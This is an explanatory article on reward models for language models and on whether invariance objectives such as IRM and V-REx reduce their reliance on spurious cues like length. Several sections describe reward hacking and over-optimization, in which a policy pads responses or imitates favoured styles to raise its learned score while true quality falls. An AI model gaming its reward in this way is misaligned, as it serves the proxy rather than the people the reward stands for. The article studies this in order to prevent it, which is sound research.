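# Do Invariance-Based Training Objectives Make Reward Models More Robust?

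## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for one to be invariant?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would judge that response to be. Developers of large language models use these scores in place of human judgement because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and paying people to grade every answer a model produces in training would be too expensive. The reward model is trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and it learns to give the picked response the higher number.

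A better response usually differs from a worse one in many ways, and only some of them make it better. If annotators tend to pick longer responses, a reward model can lower its error by giving longer responses higher scores. One proposed remedy is an invariance-based training objective, which compares data from several sources and discourages the model from relying on cues that predict annotators' choices in some sources but not in others.

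### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from the assumption that a person perceives the true reward $r$ of a response plus some random noise. Given a prompt $x$, the annotator picks response $y_1$ over $y_2$ when $r(x,y_1)+\epsilon_1 > r(x,y_2)+\epsilon_2$. If the two noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the probability of that event is

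$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.

To train the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The model gives the choice that the annotator actually made a probability of $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Taking the logarithm, flipping the sign and averaging over the dataset gives the Bradley-Terry loss:

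$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging if the model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred response two points below.

This is a form of logistic regression. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y)$. The score difference is then $w^\top\Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and the loss is that of a logistic regression with $\Delta\phi$ as its input, the winner as its label and no intercept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences. In practice, the features are usually the final hidden state of a language model, which a small linear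 layer turns into the score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. A property of the prompt alone, such as its topic, therefore cancels out unless it changes how much some property of the response affects the reward. Length does not cancel out, because it can differ between two responses to the same prompt.

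### Where developers use the scores

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model (the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to raise the average score. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, keeps the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy before this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, places this stage last, on the grounds that a learned reward is especially easy to game and should be optimised against as briefly as possible. It also subtracts a penalty from positive scores when responses are too long.

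Two simpler uses of reward models need no reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, developers generate many responses per prompt (10 to 30 or more is common), keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on those. All these uses select responses for having high scores, so they tend to produce more of whatever the reward model overvalues.

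Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its starting point is that the KL-penalised problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

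The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and so drops out of the difference between two responses. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, and training then adjusts the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

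A DPO policy thus contains an implicit reward model, which is trained on the same kind of comparisons as an explicit one and can be misled by the same cues. The term "preference model" covers both.

### Pooled data and the length cue

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the examples, wherever they came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a weakness of ERM with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can reach a low error by classifying the landscape. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

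Their remedy starts with keeping data from different environments separate. An environment is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one country's photographs, one pool of annotators, or one period of time. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one environment and 90% in another, the difference, which pooling the photographs would erase, is a hint that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

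Preference datasets differ in a similar way. *Rufus-Air* lists average response lengths, in tokens (word fragments), for three public collections of comparisons:

| Dataset | Preferred response | Rejected response | Preferred is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 1,055 | 624 | 69% |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 | 18% |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 | 8% |

Averages do not show how often the longer response won, and some of the extra length in the Arena data may be useful content. Still, if a reward model were trained on all three sources at once, length would probably predict the preferred response better in some sources than in others.

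Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out what ordinary training does with such a cue. At the start, all score differences are close to zero and every pair counts about equally, so the first update moves the parameters along the average feature difference between preferred and rejected responses. If preferred responses are longer on average, the weight on length increases in that update. For a linearised version of DPO, they prove that this weight is generally nonzero at the optimum and that more data from the same distribution does not remove it.

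In that case, length is a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in training but may not in deployment. A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. Factual accuracy would be a stable feature if annotators everywhere favoured accurate responses to the same degree.

"Spurious" also has a second sense. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. That judgement depends on what the model is for, and no statistic can settle it. A correlation can be spurious in this sense even if it is stable across environments. If every annotator pool favoured long responses equally, a developer might still want the reward model to ignore length, but a method that only looks for differences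 between environments would miss the problem. Length is sometimes relevant, though, since a user who asks for a detailed report wants a longer response than one who asks for a summary.

### Four kinds of shift

Deployment can differ from training in several ways, and they do not all call for the same remedy.

The inputs may change while people's judgement of any given pair stays the same. For example, a reward model trained on everyday chat may have to score answers about tax law. Reinforcement learning causes this shift even when the users stay the same, because the policy moves towards responses unlike those that annotators compared.

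The proportions of groups may change between training and use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in summaries than in creative writing. Suppose nine in ten training prompts ask for a story and one in ten for a summary, and a company then builds the reward model into a summarising tool. People still want the same things from stories and summaries, but a model that mostly fitted the preference for long stories will now be wrong on most of its inputs.

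The correlation between a cue and the label may change. For example, the longer response in each training pair may usually have been the more accurate one, because a stronger language model wrote it. In deployment, the policy pads its answers, so length no longer predicts accuracy. People who saw the responses would still choose the more accurate one. Arjovsky and colleagues had this kind of shift in mind, and most of the methods that followed theirs also address it.

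Finally, the preferences themselves may change, so that people choose differently between the same two responses. In another example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts are more likely than untrained users to prefer a detailed answer full of jargon. The same person's preferences also drift over time. Invariance is a poor solution here, and telling the model who is asking would help more. If experts want jargon and patients want plain words, the level of jargon has no stable relation to the label, but a model that ignores it serves neither group well.

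These shifts occur together in real deployments. The experts in the medical example also ask about more specialised topics, so both the inputs and the preferences change, and we cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which change caused it.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

Researchers use the word for at least three different properties of a model.

Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a classifier on top. They call the model invariant if the same classifier has the lowest possible loss on that representation in every environment. In a reward model, the classifier would be the final linear layer. Suppose the environments are two annotator pools, one that strongly favours long responses and one that hardly favours them at all. If the representation includes length, the best final layer gives length a large weight for the first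 pool but not for the second, so no single layer is optimal for both. Without length in the representation, one layer may be optimal for both.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, aim instead for equal loss in every environment. They reason that a model that relies on a cue will do better where the cue is stronger, so unequal losses are a sign of that reliance. But they note that a model can meet the condition of Arjovsky and colleagues and still have unequal losses. Suppose, for example, that the compared pairs in one environment all have a true reward gap of two points, and those in another all have a gap of half a point. A reward model that outputs the true rewards is optimal in both, yet its expected loss is 0.37 in the first and 0.66 in the second, because close pairs are harder to predict. Forcing the two losses to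 be equal would make this model worse.

Veitch and colleagues formalised counterfactual invariance, which requires a model's prediction for each input to stay the same when only an irrelevant attribute of that input changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define it for reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been if an attribute, say length, had taken the value $z$. The reward model is invariant to length if $r(T(z))=r(T(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$. This definition does not involve environments, but someone has to name the attribute in advance. Checking it directly also requires pairs of texts that differ only in that attribute, and Wang and colleagues observe that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into its exact counterpart of length 50.

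None of these properties guarantees the others. If all annotator pools prefer longer responses to the same degree, a reward model that relies on length can satisfy the condition of Arjovsky and colleagues while violating counterfactual invariance to length. A model that ignores length may still depend on flattery, which may influence annotators in one pool but not in another.

### What would count as more robust

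Invariance alone is easy to achieve. A reward model that gives every response the same score meets all three definitions, but it is useless. Training for invariance is useful if it gives better results under conditions absent from the training data than well-tuned ERM does with the same data. Better results can mean higher accuracy on comparisons from an unseen environment, higher accuracy on the group where the model does worst, or better responses from a policy optimised against the scores.

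ERM is a strong baseline. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it often outperforms more sophisticated methods, though it can fail badly when the test environment is very different from the training environments. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) also write that methods for learning invariant representations often do worse than ERM.

The comparison with ERM also has to be fair. Most invariance methods have a setting for the strength of the penalty, and researchers should not choose it by looking at the test conditions, because they won't have that information when they deploy a model. If a method uses extra comparison data, ERM must train on it too, since otherwise the gain may come from the data rather than the objective.

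## How do reward models fail when deployment differs from training?

Reward models become less accurate when the prompts or responses they score differ from those in their training data. On fixed test sets, accuracy often falls by a few percentage points, but it can fall much further when a cue that predicted the label in training stops predicting it or starts to predict the opposite. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the reward model's mistakes influence which responses it has to score.

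### Accuracy on shifted comparisons

An early measurement comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a public reward model and a set of human comparisons between English summaries, then machine-translated the prompts (the texts to be summarised), the responses (the summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices are right.

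| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts did. Some of that loss may come from the translation software, which can blur the difference between a good summary and a mediocre one. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced random words. As they scrambled the responses more, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident about responses that were only somewhat unlike its training data. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the responses were close to nonsense.

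In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them in five settings. In three of these, they trained on one public preference dataset and tested on five others. In another, they kept the prompts but had a different language model write the responses. In the last, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

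Reward models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training source can differ when the data shifts. Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models, and the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on held-out data but more than 90% on other datasets. Across the five settings, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. These figures appear to be the gap between the two models, so they understate the effect of the shift itself, which lowered the accuracy of both.

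These tests are meant to keep the standard for a good response fixed. *RMGAP* (2026) introduces a 1,097-item benchmark for a different problem, where the reward model has to adjust its scores because different prompts call for different preferences.

### Tuned policies in a new domain

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the quality of the responses policies write, which is what developers ultimately care about. In its summarisation test, the study trained policies on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles. A separate language model judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary. After DPO on the Reddit data, Llama-3.1-8B's summaries were judged better than the reference for 89.9% of Reddit posts and 58.1% of news articles.

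That 32-point gap overstates the harm, because the same model already had a 29-point gap before any tuning, with win rates of 45% on Reddit posts and 16% on news. Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries raised its win rate on news to 36%, and DPO then raised it to 58%. The Reddit preferences therefore helped with news, though less than with Reddit posts.

A small performance gap between environments can also be misleading. Karouzos and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses an explicit reward model, and the gap shrank to 3.8 points. It shrank because the GRPO policy did worse than the DPO policy on Reddit posts, with a win rate of 62.6%. Its win rate on news was 58.8%, almost the same as with DPO. An invariance objective could likewise narrow the gap by lowering performance in the training environment without improving it in the new one.

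The results also depend on the base model and on the judge. With OLMo-3-7B, DPO on Reddit preferences alone left a gap of a point or less. For policies trained on engineering questions and tested on cooking questions, the gaps were close to zero, but some of the policies answered cooking questions as an engineer would. A judge instructed to penalise this gave the DPO policy a win rate of 57.6% on cooking, down from 61.5% with the standard judge.

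### What reward models memorise

Accuracy figures do not show which cues a reward model has learned. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied these cues in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by training the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset, with each comparison included in 20 of them. For every comparison, they calculated how much more probability the model gave to the annotator's choice when it had trained on that comparison than when it had not. A large difference means that the model had to memorise the choice because it could not infer it from the other data. They then looked for features of the responses and annotators that predicted these differences.

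One of the two datasets, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models. The strongest predictor was which models wrote the two responses in a pair. The reward model gave high scores to the style of models that annotators usually liked. When an annotator rejected a response from such a model, the reward model did moderately worse if it had seen the pair in training and much worse if it had not.

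In the second dataset, Community, one language model wrote all the responses to a prompt, so that cue was not available. Here the reward model did markedly worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all the less educated participants had joined in a second recruitment wave, which was meant to include more of them, and the researchers conclude that the model memorised traits of that wave. These participants may instead have wanted different things from a response, in which case the problem is a change in preferences and not an artefact of recruitment.

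The reward models also relied too heavily on length and on compliance with the user's request. On unseen pairs, they tended to favour the longer or more compliant response. Such a model can still score well on its training data because it memorises the exceptions, such as a brief answer or a refusal that an annotator preferred.

These findings are associations, since Verhoeven and colleagues did not change a cue and measure the effect on scores. They also did not measure a loss of accuracy in deployment. They note that the RewardBench 2 team, which built a test set for reward models, saw a marked drop in performance after removing prompts that resembled common training data.

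### How a cue gets its weight

Moya and colleagues also derive how much weight ordinary preference training gives a cue. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt. They split the features into stable ones, which they call causal, and spurious ones. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the policy's weights minus the reference policy's, and $\Delta\phi$ the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. The DPO loss on a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$. With $\beta=1$ and reference weights of zero, this is the Bradley-Terry loss of a linear reward model, so the analysis also covers linear reward models.

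The gradient of the average loss is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi\big].$$

Each pair pulls the weights towards its own $\Delta\phi$, and pairs that the model gets wrong pull hardest. The sigmoid makes this hard to solve exactly. If the score differences are small, however, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac{z}{4}$, and the gradient becomes

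$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

Training settles where this is zero, at $\Sigma\tilde\theta=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu$. With one stable feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the weight on the spurious feature is

$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

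The two terms in the numerator are the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The term with $\mu_s$ is mean spurious bias, which occurs when preferred responses have more of the cue on average. The term with $\Sigma_{cs}$ is leakage, which occurs when the cue and the stable feature tend to differ together within a pair. Either channel is enough to make the weight nonzero, except in special cases where the terms cancel.

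Here is an example with accuracy as the stable feature and length as the spurious one. Take 100 pairs in which the responses differ by one unit of accuracy and one unit of length:

- In 60 pairs the more accurate response is also the longer one, and it wins 42 times.
- In 40 pairs the more accurate response is the shorter one, and it wins 22 times.

The more accurate response wins 64 times in all and loses 36 times, so $\mu_c=0.28$. The longer response wins 60 times and loses 40 times, so $\mu_s=0.20$. Accuracy and length point the same way in 60 pairs and opposite ways in 40, so $\Sigma_{cs}=0.20$. Both $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are 1. With $\beta=1$,

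$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2\,(0.20-0.20\times0.28)}{1-0.04}=0.30,\qquad \tilde\theta_c=\frac{2\,(0.28-0.20\times0.20)}{1-0.04}=0.50.$$

Solving the logistic regression without the approximation gives 0.32 and 0.52. Mean bias adds 0.42 to the weight on length, and leakage subtracts 0.12, because some of the longer responses' wins come from their greater accuracy. If longer responses had won exactly half the pairs, only the leakage term would have remained, and the weight on length would have been −0.12.

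The exception for cancelling terms is important. If annotators consider only accuracy, and the more accurate response wins 64% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, the longer response still wins 52.8% of all pairs because it is more often the accurate one. In this case $\mu_s=0.056$, which equals $0.20\times0.28$, so the weight on length is zero. More generally, if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and respond only to stable features, and the reward model can measure those features exactly, then logistic regression with enough data gives no weight to anything else.

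Length therefore gets a weight in this linear setting for one of two main reasons: annotators favour it, or the model measures quality imperfectly. In the case where annotators consider only accuracy, the weight on length becomes 0.07 if the model's accuracy feature points to the right response in just 80% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. Real reward models are probably often in this position, since checking facts is much harder than measuring length.

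### Which errors more data can remove

A weight on length does no harm while length keeps predicting the label as it did in training. If only the average cue difference changes between training and deployment, Moya and colleagues show that the average log-probability of people's choices changes by roughly

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s\,\big(\mu_s^{\text{deploy}}-\mu_s^{\text{train}}\big).$$

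In the example, the preferred response leads by an average of $0.50\times0.28+0.30\times0.20=0.20$ points in training. The lead falls to 0.14 if length stops predicting the winner and to 0.08 if the correlation reverses. A stronger correlation would increase the lead.

The next step is to ask how much of the error in deployment comes from having too few comparisons. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to people's choices in deployment. Let $\theta^\star$ be the best weights for deployment, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ the weights that unlimited training data would produce, and $\hat\theta$ the weights learned from $n$ pairs. Then

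$$J(\theta^\star)-J(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{J(\theta^\star)-J(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{J(\theta_{\text{train}})-J(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

Moya and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation part that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a small bias due to regularisation, so four times as many pairs roughly halve it. The shift part does not depend on $n$, so more data from the same source cannot reduce it, but data from a different source can help because it changes $\theta_{\text{train}}$. The proof requires small score differences, bounded features and weights, and a deployment distribution that is not too different from the training one.

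Their experiments show the same pattern outside the linear theory. They trained a small neural network on up to 128,000 synthetic pairs, then tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed near 25%, well below chance, however much training data it had. In another test, they fine-tuned a language model with DPO to choose between descriptions of hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and number of employees were irrelevant but correlated with quality in training. Accuracy was 92% on hotels like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed.

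The researchers built these correlations to be strong, so the results are a poor guide to how much accuracy an ordinary reward model would lose. Natural preference data rarely allow such a clean test, because their stable and spurious features are hard to separate. Still, a result from Karouzos and colleagues is consistent with theirs. When they replaced the Reddit preferences with pairs in which a stronger language model had written the preferred summaries, the DPO policy's win rate on news rose only from 58% to 63%. Pairs made the same way from news articles raised it to 79%, so better Reddit data did not make up for the lack of news data.

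### When the policy changes the test data

In all the tests so far, the researchers chose the shift. In reinforcement learning, the shift depends on the reward model itself. Unlike an image classifier, whose errors don't change the images it receives, a reward model that overrates length makes the policy write longer responses, which the reward model then has to score.

The two-feature example shows how this can go unnoticed. In every pair, the responses differ by one unit of accuracy and one of length. The model's weight on accuracy (0.50) is larger than its weight on length (0.30), so it always gives the more accurate response the higher score, and it agrees with annotators 64% of the time. A model with no weight on length would do just as well on held-out pairs. But a response that is one unit less accurate and two units longer scores 0.10 points higher than the one it is compared with.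 The training data contains no such pairs, and a policy can easily produce them by padding its responses.

The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the solution of the KL-penalised problem shows how strongly the policy favours longer responses. If the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, one more unit of length at the same accuracy makes a response $e^{0.30/0.1}\approx 20$ times as likely relative to the reference policy. A stronger penalty reduces this preference for length, but it also reduces the preference for accuracy.

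Selection also turns random errors into a bias. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Best-of-16 sampling returns the response the model overrates most, whose error is on average 1.8 standard deviations above zero. Average accuracy on a fixed test set therefore does not fully predict how a reward model will perform under optimisation, where the responses it overrates matter most.

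Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the standard experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised policies against a smaller model, that model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. This pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, is called over-optimization.

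Later work suggests what causes the gap between the two rewards. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which policies tuned with a simple measure of surface features, instead of a reward model, were often hardly worse. Their own results suggest that reward models fall back on length and compliance when scoring responses far from the training data, the kind that optimisation tends to produce. Model identity creates a related problem. During reinforcement learning, one policy writes all the responses, so the reward model no longer has better and worse models to tell apart, but the policy may still be able to raise its score by imitating the style of a model that annotators liked.

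Lin and colleagues tested the effect on the final policy with iterative DPO, in which a policy generates new responses, a reward model ranks them and the policy trains on the rankings. They measured how often a 2-billion-parameter model's answers beat GPT-4's, correcting for length. One round of ordinary DPO had brought the model to 10.1%. Two further rounds with an explicit reward model raised this to 13.6% and then 13.9%, while two rounds with DPO's implicit reward raised it to 11.0% and then 11.1%. The implicit reward, which generalized less well under shift, therefore produced the weaker policy. But neither policy got worse, so two rounds were not enough to show the decline that Gao and colleagues had found.

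When performance does fall, the cause can be hard to identify. In the summarisation test by Karouzos and colleagues, reinforcement learning with PPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on Reddit posts from 59.6% to 44.3%, even though both the reward model and the prompts came from that domain. Over-optimization could cause such a drop, but the researchers attribute at least part of it to PPO's known instability.

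Policy-induced shift is harder for invariance-based objectives to handle than a change of dataset, because they compare environments that already exist when training starts, and the policy's later responses may not resemble any of them. If no annotator has seen a response padded to five times the usual length, the reward model cannot learn from the data that length stops predicting quality at that length. Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes, or adapt the reward model during training, but an objective applied once to the original data can expose a cue that the policy will later exploit only if that cue already varies enough between environments.

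## How do IRM, V-REx and group DRO work?

All three objectives start from the same losses as ERM but combine them differently. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalises a model if its final layer is not the best one for every environment. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalises unequal losses across environments. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the highest loss of any group.

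In the formulas below, $R_e(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on the data from environment $e$, and $m$ is the number of training environments. For a reward model, $R_e$ would be the average Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons from one source.

### Colored MNIST as a two-cue problem

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape agrees with its final label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in the first training environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but a model that relies on colour is wrong on 90% of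 test images.

The objectives are easy to compare by hand if we reduce each image to its two cues. Take a rule that looks at one cue and gives probability $c$ to the label the cue points to. If the cue agrees with the label with frequency $p$, the rule's average log loss (the negative log of the probability it gives to the true label) is

$$L(c,p)=-p\ln c-(1-p)\ln(1-c).$$

For a given $p$, this is lowest at $c=p$. A shape rule should therefore have confidence 0.75, and a colour rule trained on equal amounts of data from both environments should have confidence 0.85.

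| Rule | First environment | Second environment | Training mean | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, confidence 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Colour, confidence 0.85 | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 1.724 |
| Both cues combined | 0.286 | 0.423 | 0.354 | 1.381 |
| No cue, confidence 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

ERM minimises the mean training loss, so it learns the rule that combines both cues. In log-odds, the rule gives shape a weight of $\ln 3=1.10$ and colour a weight of $\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$. It therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree, and is right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM behaved similarly, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% at test.

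### IRM and its gradient penalty

IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that solve a two-level problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The outer level minimises the ordinary loss. The inner level requires a single classifier on the representation to be optimal in every environment. A representation that includes colour fails because the best weight on colour is $\ln 9=2.20$ in the first environment and $\ln 4=1.39$ in the second. Shape alone passes because its best weight is 1.10 in both. An empty representation also passes, but it has a higher loss, 0.693, so the outer level selects shape.

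Solving this problem directly is impractical for a neural network because every change to $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier for each environment again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore turn the constraint into a penalty.

The obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, can lead an optimiser away from the solution. Suppose the representation outputs shape and $k$ times colour, and $w$ ignores the colour output. The best weights on that output are $2.20/k$ and $1.39/k$. As $k$ shrinks, the representation contains less colour, but the distance grows without limit until it drops to zero at $k=0$. An optimiser that gradually reduces the distance would therefore increase $k$, which adds colour to the representation.

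They replace the distance with the slope of each environment's loss at $w$. The slope is zero at the best classifier, and for a convex loss such as log loss, a zero slope also guarantees that the classifier is the best one. A loophole remains. If we divide $\Phi$ by 100 and multiply $w$ by 100, the predictions stay the same but the slope becomes 100 times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$ in advance. This costs nothing, as Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, explain, because $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single fixed number, 1.0, is enough. The result is IRMv1:

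$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, so it outputs the prediction. The number $w$ is a "dummy" classifier that multiplies this output. Training never changes $w$, but the gradient of the penalty passes through it to $\Phi$, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*.

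Raising $w$ slightly above 1 would make every prediction more confident, and lowering it would do the opposite. The penalty is zero if neither change would reduce the loss in any environment. For a rule that uses a single cue, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $z(c-p)$, where $c$ is the rule's confidence, $p$ is the cue's accuracy in that environment, and $z=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ is the log-odds. The colour rule with confidence 0.85 has a slope of $-0.087$ in the first environment, where it is underconfident, and $+0.087$ in the second, where it is overconfident. These slopes cancel in pooled data, so ERM leaves the rule as it is. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding them, so each environment adds 0.0075 to the penalty. The shape rule has a slope of zero in both environments.

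The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for shape than for this colour rule once $\lambda$ exceeds $(0.562-0.423)/0.0075\approx18.6$. Adjusting the colour rule's confidence raises this threshold only to about 19.5, because lowering it would make the rule even more underconfident in the first environment.

Each training step draws a small batch of examples from every environment, computes the loss with the outputs multiplied by the dummy, and takes the derivative with respect to the dummy. Squaring the derivative from one batch would overestimate the penalty, because sampling noise also adds to the square. Arjovsky and colleagues instead split the batch into two random halves and multiply their derivatives, which gives the right value on average. The program then adds the losses and penalties and updates $\Phi$. For Colored MNIST, they kept $\lambda$ low until epoch 190 (an epoch is one pass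 through the data) and then raised it sharply. Arjovsky and colleagues found this schedule by grid search, according to *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021).

The resulting network had 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test. The best possible model that uses only shape would have 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some non-invariant models could also pass the IRMv1 check.

### V-REx and extrapolated environments

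Krueger and colleagues start from the test environments that a model might face. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first training environment and 80% in the second, so mixing their data gives an agreement between 80% and 90%. The test environment, at 10%, is outside this range. To reach it, Krueger and colleagues allow mixtures with negative weights. A weight of 2 on the second environment and $-1$ on the first gives an agreement of $2\times80\%-90\%=70\%$, and weights of 8 and $-7$ give exactly 10%.

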